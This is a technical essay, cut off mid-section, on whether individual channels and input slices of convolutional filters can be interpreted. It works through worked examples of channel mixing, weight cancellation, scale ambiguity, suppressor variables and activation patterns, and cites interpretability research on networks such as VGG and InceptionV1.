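# Are single channels of a convolutional filter interpretable?

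## Filters, slices and channels, and what it means to interpret one

A convolutional neural network is a type of neural network used mainly for images. Each layer takes in a set of two-dimensional grids of numbers, slides small grids of weights across them and outputs a new set of grids for the next layer. A colour photograph enters as three grids, which hold the amounts of red, green and blue at each pixel. The final output is a list of scores, for instance one for each of a thousand kinds of object. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the scores fit a large collection of labelled pictures, so the finished network comes with no explanation of what a given weight is for.

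People who study trained networks try to describe what the parts do, and in a convolutional network they often start with the channels. A channel is one of the grids of numbers that a layer outputs. Researchers speak of edge channels, curve channels and dog-head channels, as if each were a labelled part in a machine. How accurate these names are depends on the arithmetic a layer does with its channels.

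### The arithmetic of one layer

A convolutional layer computes each output channel using one k by k grid of weights per input channel. Each grid is a *slice*, and the slices that produce one output channel together form a *filter*, whose size is k by k by the number of input channels. A *channel* is a map of data produced by applying one filter at every position. Other writers use these words more loosely. Some call a channel a unit or a neuron, many use "filter" for both the map and the weights, and "kernel" can mean a slice, a filter or all the weights of a layer.

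*Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through a small example with two 3 by 3 input channels. The first channel holds the numbers 0 to 8 in reading order, and the second holds 1 to 9. The filter has two 2 by 2 slices, the first containing 0, 1, 2, 3 and the second 1, 2, 3, 4. The first slice is placed over the top left corner of the first channel, and the overlapping numbers are multiplied and the products added, giving 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. The second slice does the same on the second channel, giving 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37. The output at this position is their sum, 56. Sliding both slices to the three remaining positions gives 72, 104 and 120, which complete the output channel. The output channel contains only these totals, not the separate results from each slice, such as 19 and 37. This weighted summing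 of several input channels into one output channel is called *channel mixing*.

In general form:

y_o = b_o + Σ_i (W_oi ⋆ x_i)

Here x_i is input channel i, W_oi is the slice that connects input channel i to output channel o, and b_o is the bias, a single number added to every value in the output map. The star stands for the sliding, multiplying and adding. The *Conv2d* reference page for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, gives the same formula and calls the operation cross-correlation. A strict mathematical convolution first rotates the slice by half a turn, but this makes no practical difference when training sets the weights.

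A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows the sum. It keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the small filter above had a bias of −80. Its four outputs would become −24, −8, 24 and 40, and the ReLU would turn these into 0, 0, 24 and 40. The channel would be active only in the bottom row. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, put a ReLU after every hidden layer of the networks now known as VGG. The sum mixes all the input channels, but the ReLU acts on each output channel separately, so it is the only step here that gives individual channels a special status.

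Real layers are much larger than the textbook case. Every VGG network has a layer with 128 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 by 3 slices. Its 256 filters have 128 slices each, for a total of 32,768 slices. Each slice has nine of its filter's 1,152 weights. The layer has 294,912 weights in all, or 295,168 parameters with the 256 biases. Looking at each slice for one second would take about nine hours, and the widest VGG layers, with 512 input and 512 output channels, have eight times as many slices.

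A program stores all these weights in one array, W[o, i, x, y], indexed by output channel o, input channel i and position (x, y) within the slice. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss et al., 2021) points out that fixing both channels leaves a two-dimensional grid, which is easy to draw. That grid is the slice. Fixing only the output channel leaves the whole filter, a three-dimensional block that is much harder to draw.

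### Two claims in one sentence

"This channel detects vertical edges" can be a claim about a slice or about an output channel. For a slice, the evidence is only the nine weights between one input channel and one output channel, which are read as an edge detector because they are negative on the left and positive on the right. For an output channel, the claim concerns the map y_o, after all 128 slices have contributed and the ReLU has set negative values to zero, and the evidence is the channel's response to images. Either claim can be true while the other is false. A filter may contain a perfect edge-shaped slice whose contribution the other 127 outweigh, and an output channel may respond reliably to vertical edges although no slice in its filter looks like an edge detector.

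The difference hardly shows in the first layer of a network, which partly explains why people got into the habit of reading single channels. The input channels there are red, green and blue. Because there are only three and their meanings are known in advance, one can overlay the three slices of a filter and view them as a small colour picture. The best-known pictures of this kind come from AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest of 2012. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* describes its 96 first-layer filters as oriented edge and frequency detectors alongside colour-opponent blobs, which are patches that set one colour against another. Teachers still begin with first-layer filters. For example, a university lecture by Farhadi and Pratt (2026) shows those of AlexNet and three later networks side by side.

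Each of these pictures shows a whole filter, with all three slices aligned and each in the correct colour. Looking at one slice out of 128 in a deeper layer is a different method, though the change is easy to miss. The equivalent picture would show all 128 slices together and need 128 primary colours. Voss and colleagues give this as one reason why the input weights of later layers are hard to display, and they noted in 2021 that few researchers looked at weights beyond the first layer.

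Textbooks encourage readers to interpret output channels one at a time. Deep Learning with Python's *Interpreting what ConvNets learn* advises plotting each channel as a separate 2D image because each one "encodes relatively independent features". Its example plots the sixth channel of the first layer of a small network, trained to tell dogs from cats, when given a photograph of a cat. It remarks that the channel appears to encode a diagonal edge detector. Plotting channels is a sensible way to get to know a network, but one plot from one photograph is weak evidence of what a channel encodes.

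Dive into Deep Learning takes nearly the opposite view. It calls the idea that a network learns its representation separately for each channel naive, because training optimises the channels "to be jointly useful". It suggests that edge detection may correspond to a direction in the space of channels rather than to a single channel. Neither book offers a measurement at this point, so they don't settle the question.

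### Local codes, distributed codes and directions

That vocabulary comes from *Distributed Representations*, a chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986). The chapter is about networks of simple units in general, and it long predates convolutional networks trained on a million photographs. In a *local representation*, each entity has its own unit. In a *distributed representation*, a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe this as a many-to-many relationship between concepts and neurons.

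The table illustrates the difference with an invented three-channel code. It shows each channel's output at a position where the image contains a dog, a car or a cat.

| Object at the position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 1 + channel 2 − channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the three channels in the table responds to a mixture of things. Channel 1 responds to dogs and cats, for example, and channel 2 to dogs and cars. No single channel picks out dogs, but a combination of them does. Adding the first two channels and subtracting the third gives 2 for a dog and 0 for anything else in the table. A weighted combination like this is called a *direction*, a term from geometry. At each position, a layer with C channels outputs C numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with C axes. A set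 of C weights defines a line through that space, and the weighted combination measures how far along the line the point lies.

A single channel is the direction in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) treats single channels this way to compare them with combinations on equal terms. The next layer also works with directions. At each position in its window, a filter has one weight for every input channel, so it adds a weighted combination of channels to its sum. This combination can amount to a single channel only where all the other weights are zero or close to it.

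The code in the table has as many objects as channels, so each object can have a direction that is unaffected by the other two objects. A network may also store more features than it has channels, which is called superposition, and the features' directions then interfere with one another.

Hinton and colleagues discuss convenience as one reason to expect local codes. One can attach a name to a local unit, and naming a pattern seems harder. They were writing about networks whose builders set the connections by hand, and they warned that even the builder's feeling of understanding such a network "can often be illusory" if its behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences. There is even less reason for confidence with a trained network, since nobody put the knowledge in. They did not claim that distributed codes are everywhere, however. They expected separate modules for very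 different kinds of thing, with distributed patterns inside the modules, and they admitted that the line between local and distributed codes is hard to draw cleanly once local units activate their neighbours.

The University of Toronto slides compare calling a representation distributed to calling an object "moving", presumably because both descriptions need a frame of reference. A channel that responds to dogs and cats is part of a distributed code if the list of concepts is "dog, cat, car", but it may be a local representation of "furry animal" if that concept is added to the list. Whether a channel stands for one thing therefore depends partly on the words people use to describe it, so any test of a channel also tests the label it has been given.

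### Evidence for a label, and four tests

Labels for output channels come mostly from two kinds of picture. *Feature visualisation* starts from noise or a blank image and follows the gradient to change the pixels step by step until the channel responds as strongly as possible. *Top-activating images* are the pictures in a collection that make the channel respond most strongly. A third method, *ablation*, replaces the channel's output with zero or another constant and measures how the network's final output changes.

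A label based on such pictures can be wrong in several ways. Fong and Vedaldi ask whether a single filter encodes a concept "fully" and whether it does so "exclusively". A channel is *complete* for a concept if it marks every instance without help from other channels, and *exclusive* if it responds only to that concept. There is a trade-off between the two, because a channel's output is graded and somebody has to choose the level that counts as a response. Raising that level removes false alarms but also excludes weaker true instances. Top-activating images are the extreme case of a high level, so they tend to make a channel look more exclusive than it is and provide no information about completeness.

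The third test is whether the channel is a better axis for the concept than other directions in the same layer. A channel can do respectably on the first two tests and still do worse than a combination of channels, or no better than a random direction, in which case there was no reason to single it out. The fourth test is whether the network uses the channel for the concept in its label. A channel may track dogs reliably while later layers ignore it or use it for something else. Testing this requires ablation or some other intervention, because a correlation between the channel and the concept doesn't show how the network uses the channel.

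In an invented example, a network sorts photographs of animals. Feature visualisation of channel 17 in a late layer produces a muzzle between two hanging ears, so a researcher labels the channel "dog head". She then runs 1,000 new photographs through the network, 100 of which contain a dog's head. Channel 17 responds to 60 photographs, all of dogs' heads, so on this sample it is exclusive. It is far from complete, because it misses the other 40 dogs, nearly all of them breeds with upright ears. A combination of channels 17 and 203 picks out 95 of the 100 dogs with no false alarms, so channel 17 alone is not the best axis for "dog head". Finally, she sets channel 17 to zero. The network's outputs on dog photographs barely change, perhaps because channel 203 and others carry enough of the same information, so she has no evidence that the network depends on channel 17 to recognise dogs.

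If she had labelled the channel "dog head with hanging ears", it might have passed for complete as well. In practice, there is a good deal of freedom in choosing a label. Deep Learning with Python visualises one filter in a middle layer of Xception, a larger network trained on photographs, and describes the resulting pattern as horizontal lines, somewhat like water or fur. Those are three different labels, and a channel that was complete and exclusive for horizontal lines would not be exclusive for fur, because it would also respond to window blinds.

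## Why one input slice of a filter can mislead

Calling a slice an edge detector based on its appearance leaves out what the other slices add to the same sum. It also leaves out how large the values in each input channel are and how the channels vary together.

### Two edge detectors that cancel

A first-layer filter that is one pixel high and three pixels wide might have a red slice of [−1, 0, 1], a green slice of [1, 0, −1] and a blue slice of all zeros. On its own, the red slice appears to detect edges where the image gets brighter towards the right, and the green slice appears to detect edges where it gets darker. The table shows each slice's contribution for different colours of the left and right pixels, with each colour channel at 0 or 1.

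| Left pixel to right pixel | Red slice | Green slice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black to white | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Black to red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green to red | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red to green | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Red to red | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An edge between two greys gives 0 however sharp it is, because the two contributions cancel. An edge from black to red gives 1, and an edge between green and red gives 2 if the red is on the right. (With the red on the left the sum is −2, which a ReLU turns into 0.) The green slice is the red slice with its signs reversed, so the filter as a whole applies one edge detector to the difference between the two channels:

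y = [−1, 0, 1] ⋆ (R − G)

This filter detects red-green edges. Someone who looked only at the red slice would call it a vertical edge detector and would wrongly expect it to respond in the simplest case, a dark object on a light background. In the first layer, overlaying the slices as a colour picture would prevent this mistake, because one side would look reddish and the other greenish.

Trained networks do contain filters of roughly this kind. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* reports that the colour-responsive units in AlexNet's first layer compute linear features and are broadly tuned to two directions in colour space. Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, also found low-dimensional opponent colour spaces in the early stages of a trained network. Beyond the first layer, they found channels tuned to single hues all around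 the colour circle and, in deeper layers, channels in which colour and shape are tightly entangled.

In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) found that 40% of the 96 filters in VGG-M's first layer are selective for colour. For each filter, they averaged up to 100 of the image crops with the strongest responses, giving more weight to stronger responses, and measured how far the colours in the average picture strayed from the line of greys. When they ran the network on greyscale versions of its test photographs, the share of wrong first guesses rose from 27.50% to 51.12%. Some of that rise may come from the greyscale images being unfamiliar to a network trained in colour, but it still suggests that the network relies on colour.

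A unit that responds strongly to two opposite colours is not necessarily opponent. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, use the physiologists' definition, under which some colours must raise the response above its baseline and others must lower it below. They object to a later measure by Rafegas and Vanrell, who counted a unit as double opponent (opponent in both colour and space) if it was selective for two colours roughly opposite in hue. Such a unit might subtract one colour from the other, or it might simply respond to both. The strongest responses can't distinguish these cases because they don't show what lowers the response.

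Harris and colleagues therefore measured what raised and what lowered each channel's response. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with between 1 and 32 channels in the second layer. They then showed the networks greyscale gratings and a full circle of hues, using the response to a black image as the baseline. For one network with four channels in that layer, they also drew pictures of the pixels that would raise each channel's response. Three of the pictures looked like greyscale edge filters, and the fourth looked like a centre and surround in contrasting colours. But the measurements showed that the three channels that looked greyscale were opponent in colour as well as in space, while the fourth was opponent in neither, because no hue or grating pushed it below its baseline. The pictures reflected every input slice of the filters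 involved, so a single slice is unlikely to have been a better guide.

Colour opponency also depended on the architecture. When the second layer had only one channel, that channel was colour-opponent in nearly all the networks, and the share fell as the layer got wider. Even before training, the colours that most excited and most inhibited each channel tended to line up with the extremes of the red, green and blue values, which Harris and colleagues attributed to the convolutional architecture. A red-cyan pair in a trained network may therefore result partly from the way computers store images.

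The stimuli matter too. The red-green edge filter above would give 0 for every greyscale grating and every uniform patch of colour, the two sets of stimuli Harris and colleagues used, so their tests would miss it. *Color for object recognition* describes a method better suited to such a filter. It starts from the image patches with the strongest responses, divides each patch into segments by colour and then changes the hue and strength of each segment's colour separately. In the networks studied in that paper, kernels that combine colour and spatial opponency emerge gradually with depth.

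### The size of a slice depends on the size of its input

The size of a slice's weights, like its appearance, is an unreliable guide to its importance, because its contribution also depends on the activations in its input channel. Studying only the slices with the largest weights can therefore miss ones that contribute more. For example, each slice in a 1 by 1 convolution is a single number. A slice with weight 2 and an input activation of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the sum. A slice with weight 0.5 and an input activation of 4 adds 2.0, which is ten times as much with a quarter of the weight.

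One can always trade size between a slice and its input without changing the output. For any positive number c,

(W_oi / c) ⋆ (c · x_i) = W_oi ⋆ x_i

Slices in a trained ReLU network can be rescaled without changing the network's output, because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying all of a filter's weights and its bias by 10 makes its output channel ten times as large. If every slice applied to that channel in the next layer is then divided by 10, the network gives the same answers. Those slices keep their shape, so an edge still looks like an edge, but they are a tenth of their old size and fall in any ranking by size that doesn't take the activations into account.

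Many networks place *batch normalisation* between the convolution and the ReLU, and this adds more factors of the same kind. For each output channel it takes the value z computed by the filter and returns

γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, which come from the current batch of images during training and from stored values afterwards. Training sets γ and β along with the weights. Doubling all the weights of a filter also doubles σ, so the overall size of the raw weights doesn't affect the trained filter's output, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The effective slice is the raw slice times γ/σ, so if γ is negative, every slice in the filter works with its signs reversed. A slice that looks like a detector for dark-to-light edges may then be part of a filter that responds to light-to-dark ones.

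The factor γ/σ is the same for all slices of a filter, so it can't change their order within that filter. The normalisation in the previous layer can, because it gives each input channel its own γ, which sets how widely the channel's values spread before the ReLU. If γ is 0.1 for one input channel and 4 for another, the spreads are the same as in the example above, but a drawing of the convolution weights shows neither number.

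Inputs that have passed through a ReLU have another peculiarity: they are never negative, so their average is above zero in any channel that is ever active. Call the average of input channel i m_i. Away from the borders of the image, the slice's contribution splits into two parts:

W_oi ⋆ x_i = m_i · (sum of the weights in W_oi) + W_oi ⋆ (x_i − m_i)

The part of a slice's output that comes from the channel's average value is the same at every position and in every image, so it acts as a bias even though it comes from the weights. Suppose all nine weights in a 3 by 3 slice are −0.1 and the channel averages 2. The constant part is then −0.9 × 2 = −1.8. If the channel hardly varies, the slice mostly raises the threshold that the rest of the filter has to overcome. Drawn as an image, however, the slice is a uniform dark square, which somebody might mistake for a detector of dark patches. Because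 the input is never negative, this slice can never raise the output.

Conversely, a slice can look unlike an edge detector but work as one. The slice [0, 1, 2] has no negative weights. It gives 12 on a flat stretch of input with values 4, 4, 4 and 14 on an edge with values 3, 4, 5. If the filter's bias is −12, the results are 0 and 2, the same as [−1, 0, 1] would give without a bias. But on a flat stretch of 5, 5, 5, [0, 1, 2] gives 3 after the bias, while [−1, 0, 1] still gives 0. So [0, 1, 2] responds to a mixture of edges and overall level, in proportions that depend on how the input channel usually behaves.

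### Two input channels that agree

Recording the activations removes the ambiguity of scale, but it doesn't always determine a unique set of weights. Suppose two input channels always have the same value x. A filter with weights (3, −2) computes 3x − 2x = x, and a filter with weights (0.5, 0.5) computes 0.5x + 0.5x = x. The outputs are identical, but if we look only at the second channel's slice, that channel appears to be evidence against whatever the filter detects in the first case and evidence for it in the second.

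Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 works equally well on this input, so training on it alone does not favour a particular pair. Adding *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, pulls all weights towards zero. The penalty is 9 + 4 = 13 for (3, −2) and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5). For weights w and 1 − w, the penalty w² + (1 − w)² is smallest where 2w − 2(1 − w) = 0, at w = 0.5, so weight decay favours the even split.

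When two input channels are identical, the error gives the same gradient for a filter's matching weights on both, so plain gradient descent moves them by equal amounts and preserves the gap between them from random initialization. Only weight decay closes the gap, and it may do so slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, each step shrinks the gap by a factor of 0.99995, so halving it takes about 14,000 steps. Part of what one sees in the two slices can therefore be left over from the initialization.

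Weight decay also favors channels with larger values. If the second channel is always twice the first, the weights must now satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, and the pair with the smallest penalty is (0.2, 0.4). When the first channel is 1, the two channels contribute 0.2 and 0.8. The larger channel accounts for most of the output, although both carry the same information and its scale was arbitrary.

Real channels seldom agree perfectly, so the two filters' outputs usually differ, by 2.5 times the difference between the channels. If the channels typically differ by 0.01, the outputs differ by 0.025, which could easily be too little to matter in training. On an unusual image, the gap may be large. If the first channel is at 1 and the second at 0, the weights (3, −2) give 3 and the weights (0.5, 0.5) give 0.5. Reading a slice as "for" or "against" then means something, but only for a kind of input that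 was very rare in training.

### Weights that remove noise

Partially correlated channels cause a subtler problem. If one input is a signal plus noise, x₁ = s + n, and the other is the noise alone, x₂ = n, then the weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, since (s + n) − n = s. The two weights are equal in magnitude, but the second input contains none of the signal, and its weight serves only to remove the noise from the first.

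Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used this example to warn people who analyse brain recordings. One electrode might pick up brain activity and a strong heartbeat, while a second picks up only the heartbeat. A model that decodes the brain activity gives weight to both electrodes, and a researcher who maps the weights onto the brain concludes that the activity is present in both places. Haufe and colleagues imagine that a surgeon using such a map to decide where to cut may cut the wrong areas and miss the right ones.

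The weight on the noise input can be positive, and it can be larger in size than the weight on the signal input. In another of their examples, the average of the first input differs between two classes, the average of the second does not, and the noise in the two inputs is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second input twice the weight of the first. The second input's correlation with the class is only 0.04, but including it raises the correlation between the model's output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a general formula for inputs of the form x₁ = a₁s + d₁n and x₂ = d₂n, where s is the signal and n is the noise. The weights that recover s are 1/a₁ and −d₁/(a₁d₂). If the second input contains only a faint copy of the noise, with d₂ = 0.1 and a₁ = d₁ = 1, the weights are 1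 and −10. Ranking the inputs by the size of their weights would then put the one with no signal far ahead.

Haufe and colleagues correct for this by turning the question around. The weights describe how to get from the inputs to the output. They ask how the output is reflected in each input:

x_i = a_i · ŝ + e_i

Here ŝ is the model's output, and e_i is the part of input i that is uncorrelated with the output. The numbers a_i form what they call the *activation pattern*. To find a_i, take the covariance of both sides with ŝ. The covariance of ŝ with itself is its variance, and the covariance of e_i with ŝ is zero, which leaves

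a_i = Cov(x_i, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

In the example, ŝ equals the signal s. If signal and noise are uncorrelated, Cov(s + n, s) is the variance of s, so a₁ = 1, and Cov(n, s) is zero, so a₂ = 0. The weights (1, −1) therefore give the pattern (1, 0).

The same result follows from the weights w and the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs, because the product Σw gives the covariance of each input with the output. Suppose the signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 4. Then x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. The entries of Σw are 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1 and 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0. Dividing them by the variance of the output, which is 1, gives (1, 0). For a model with several outputs, the formula is A = ΣWΣ_ŝ⁻¹, where each column of W holds the weights for one output and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs.

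The formula also shows that weights can be read directly if the inputs are uncorrelated with one another. The pattern is then each weight times the variance of its input, up to a common factor, so a positive weight means a positive relation and a zero weight means none. Haufe and colleagues say real brain data hardly ever meet this condition. Photographs don't meet it either, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, as do the red, green and blue channels at one pixel.

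The pattern is (1, 1) for both filters with duplicate inputs, (3, −2) and (0.5, 0.5), because both inputs rise and fall with the output. The pattern also separates the noise example from the colour example, which the weights alone can't do. At an edge, let r be the step in the red channel and g the step in the green channel. The red-green filter computes r − g, so its weights on the two steps are (1, −1), the same as in the noise example. Suppose each step combines a change in brightness, L, with a change in hue, h, so that r = L + h and g = L − h, and that L and h are uncorrelated. The output is then 2h and the pattern is (0.5, −0.5). Unlike the second input in the noise example, the green channel carries part of what the filter detects, so the same weights can have different meanings depending on the input.

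### From brain recordings to convolutional networks

For a convolutional filter, the inputs in this formula are all the numbers under its window. A filter in the VGG layer with 128 input channels and 3 by 3 slices has 1,152 inputs, so its pattern is a block the same size as the filter. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to deep image networks in *Learning how to explain neural networks* and called one resulting method PatternNet.

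They conclude from the same two-input example that the direction of a weight vector is largely determined by what the filter has to remove. To remove the noise, the weights must be at right angles to the direction in which the noise varies, so if the noise changes direction, the weights have to turn with it. If the signal changes direction, in the two-input case it is enough to rescale the weights or flip their signs. Without such structured noise, the smallest weight vector that extracts the signal points along the signal itself. One has to measure which of the two situations holds inside a deep network.

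Kindermans and colleagues tested four kinds of direction for each filter in VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights trained on the ImageNet photographs. They compared the filter's own weights, random directions, the covariance pattern and a refined pattern described below. They used each direction to estimate the part of the input that carries the filter's output, subtracted that part, and checked how well the best linear combination of the remainder could still predict the output. With a good direction, the remainder predicts the output poorly. They computed the scores on the 50,000 validation images, which they had not used for fitting.

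In the first layer, the weights captured some of the signal, so filters and patterns are similar there. In the higher layers, the weights did little better than random directions. The learned patterns did far better in every layer. These results are consistent with reading first-layer filters as pictures, but they are strong evidence against reading deeper filters that way. They concern whole filters, and a single slice is a small piece of a weight vector that already doesn't point along the signal.

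The patterns' success is less impressive than it sounds, because Kindermans and colleagues derived them from the same criterion they used to score them. That doesn't explain why the weights scored poorly. In a separate test, they divided each photograph into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the patches by importance according to each method, and replaced them with their average colour, starting with the most important. If a ranking is good, the network's confidence in its original answer should fall quickly. The plain covariance pattern did even worse than the weights, although all methods beat a random order. The refined pattern did best by a large margin.

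The refinement accounts for the ReLU. When a filter's sum is negative, the ReLU returns zero, so the weights only need to remove the noise in windows where the sum is positive. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate one pattern from the windows with positive sums and another from the rest. On the first test, the two versions scored about equally in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the refined version did clearly better in the final, fully connected layers. The formula of Haufe and colleagues is exact for a linear model, but these results suggest that it needs at least this refinement before one applies it throughout a network.

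Later papers mostly discuss this problem in terms of *suppressor variables*, which are inputs unrelated to the target that improve the prediction by cancelling noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) repeats the (1, −1) example and notes that common methods for explaining machine learning models have the same problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) similarly criticizes popular methods that score the importance of inputs, and adds that such scores can't answer causal questions. Changing a suppressor may change the model's output without affecting the target in the real world.

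*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) compares methods mathematically on a two-input problem. The covariance pattern gives the suppressor exactly zero importance. Two tests that alter the inputs give it nonzero importance when it is positively correlated with the other input. One shuffles an input's values between examples and measures how much worse the model gets, and the other replaces inputs one after another and tracks the output.

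Whether that is a mistake depends on what one wants to know. For a surgeon who wants to locate the signal, any credit to the heartbeat electrode is an error. But somebody who studies a trained network usually wants to know what the network does with its inputs, and the network does use x₂. Without it, the output would be s + n instead of s. It would be just as wrong to take the pattern (1, 0) to mean that the second slice does nothing. The pattern and the interference tests measure different things about the slice, and a picture of its weights doesn't show either.

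### Measuring a slice at work

The most direct replacement for looking at a slice is to record what it adds to the sum. This means running real images through the network and, for one filter, saving the map W_oi ⋆ x_i for every input channel before adding the maps up. The VGG layer above has 128 such maps per filter. Saving them for all 256 filters would produce about 100 million numbers for one standard-size photograph, so it is better to pick a filter first.

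These contributions don't depend on how the network divides size between a slice and its input, because the factors cancel in the product. Subtracting each map's average over many images removes the part that acts as a bias. Two large contributions may still add up to nothing. To account for this, each slice can be given a share of the output's variance, since the variance of the sum equals the total, over all input channels, of the covariance between each contribution and the sum. The shares always add up to 100%. For single-number slices, the share is the weight times the pattern, w_i · a_i. Kindermans and colleagues use much the same product, with the refined pattern, in their PatternAttribution method.

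The other measurement is to remove an input channel and see what the filter's output becomes. The table applies both to the examples above.

| Example | Weights | Shares of the output's variance | Output with the second input set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and noise | (1, −1) | 100% and 0% | Signal plus noise |
| Red and green edges | (1, −1) | 50% and 50% | Red edges, including those in grey objects |
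| Identical channels | (3, −2) | 300% and −200% | Three times too large |
| Identical channels | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% and 50% | Half as large |

In the noise example the two measurements disagree, and both are needed. The second input has no share in the output's variance, but with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, removing it lowers the correlation between output and signal from 1 to about 0.45. A share of zero together with a large effect of removal indicates a slice that removes noise that another slice lets through. Shares above 100% or below zero mean that large contributions are cancelling, and that one should look at the slices involved as a group.

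Before the ReLU, setting an input channel to zero only subtracts its contribution, so the removal test adds information only if one also looks at the output after the ReLU. Suppose a slice contributes −14 at some position. If the full sum there is −24, removing the slice raises it to −10, and the output after the ReLU is zero either way. If the full sum is 8, removing the slice raises both the sum and the output to 22. Averages over whole images tend to hide this difference, so it helps to count separately the positions where the removal switches the channel on or off.

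The result of removing a channel also depends on the value that replaces it. Zero is a natural choice for a channel that is usually inactive. For a channel that is almost always near 2, zero is an extreme value, and the test mostly measures the loss of the hidden bias. Setting the channel to its average avoids that. Neither choice solves the problem of correlated channels, because removing one of a pair creates an input that no photograph produces. With the weights (3, −2), removing either channel alone has a large effect, while removing both sets the output to zero, as it does with (0.5, 0.5). For strongly correlated input channels, removing them together is the reliable test.

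## Reading slices together with the channels they connect

First-layer slices are readable because their inputs are known. A slice in a deeper layer connects two channels of unknown meaning, so its weights are only an arrangement of positive and negative numbers. Once we know what both channels respond to, we can read the same weights as a rule about images, such as "a wheel near the bottom of the window raises the output of a car channel." *Visualizing Weights* compares this to reverse engineering a compiled program, where one has to name the stored values before the instructions make sense.

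The methods in that article come from work on InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 trained on ImageNet. Its layers have names such as conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b (in that order), and its channels have numbers.

### Naming both ends of a slice

The simplest method is to draw a slice between feature visualisations of the two channels it connects. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) does this for a 5 by 5 slice between an early curve detector and a more sophisticated one of the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. Because the input channel detects curves, the arc means that a piece of curve raises the output wherever it is tangent to the larger curve. Without the visualisations, one might take the slice for a detector of bright arcs. The slice from an early detector of the opposite orientation has negative weights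 along the arc. If the two orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where they match better.

A reading of this kind is only as reliable as the labels on the two channels. *Zoom In* describes a bad case in which each channel has five unrelated meanings, so the slice stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Voss and colleagues generally choose to draw the slices with the largest weights, which is a problem because the size of a slice's weights depends on the scale of its input.

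### Many slices side by side

Drawing the slices from several input channels next to one another shows more of the filter. With two families of related channels, one can draw a whole grid, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, did this for four early and four late curve detectors whose orientations are 90 degrees apart. The slices on the diagonal of the grid, which connect equal orientations, are excitatory, and the others are inhibitory. From one row to the next, the pattern of weights turns with the orientation of the detector. In symbols,

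w(a → b) = w(T(a) → T(b))

Here a and b each stand for a channel at a position, w is the weight between them, and T rotates both the positions and the preferred orientations by 90 degrees. The architecture doesn't enforce this rule, and the trained weights follow it only approximately.

The pattern makes the reading of each slice more credible. A single arc of positive weights could be an accident, and its labels could reflect wishful thinking, but both explanations are much less likely for four arcs that rotate with labels taken from other evidence. The same article finds a similar regularity in channels that respond to one hue in the centre and its opposite around it. The weights between these channels are positive when the hues are the same, negative when they differ slightly, and near zero when they are very different. But in both cases the researchers picked channels with simple weights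 to make the pattern easy to see. The full curve family has ten orientations, and other colour channels respond to a range of hues and have more complicated weights.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their reading of the curve detectors by building a small network with hand-set weights that followed the algorithm they had read off InceptionV1. Its curve channels approximated the trained ones on synthetic curves of many radii and orientations, but handled colours and textures less well. This is about as strong as evidence for a reading of slices gets, because a network built from a wrong account of the algorithm probably wouldn't have detected curves. It shows that the connections they understood are enough for curve detection, but the trained channels may still do other things through connections that the copy lacks.

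A grid of slices shows each input channel separately at every position. One can also take the weights of all input channels at a single position. These weights form a direction in the input layer, and feature visualisation works on directions as well as channels. It produces one picture per position, so a 5 by 5 filter becomes 25 pictures, however many input channels it has. For a car channel in InceptionV1, the upper pictures show car windows and the lower ones show wheels. No single slice would reveal this layout if several input channels detect wheels together. But feature visualisation produces only one image for the whole weight vector, so it hides cases where a position responds to several very different things.

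### A few factors in place of hundreds of slices

*Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) looks for a small number of channel combinations that account for most of a filter. For a filter with 5 by 5 slices and 128 input channels, put the weights in a matrix M with 25 rows, one per position, and 128 columns, one per channel. The method approximates M by a product:

M ≈ S · C

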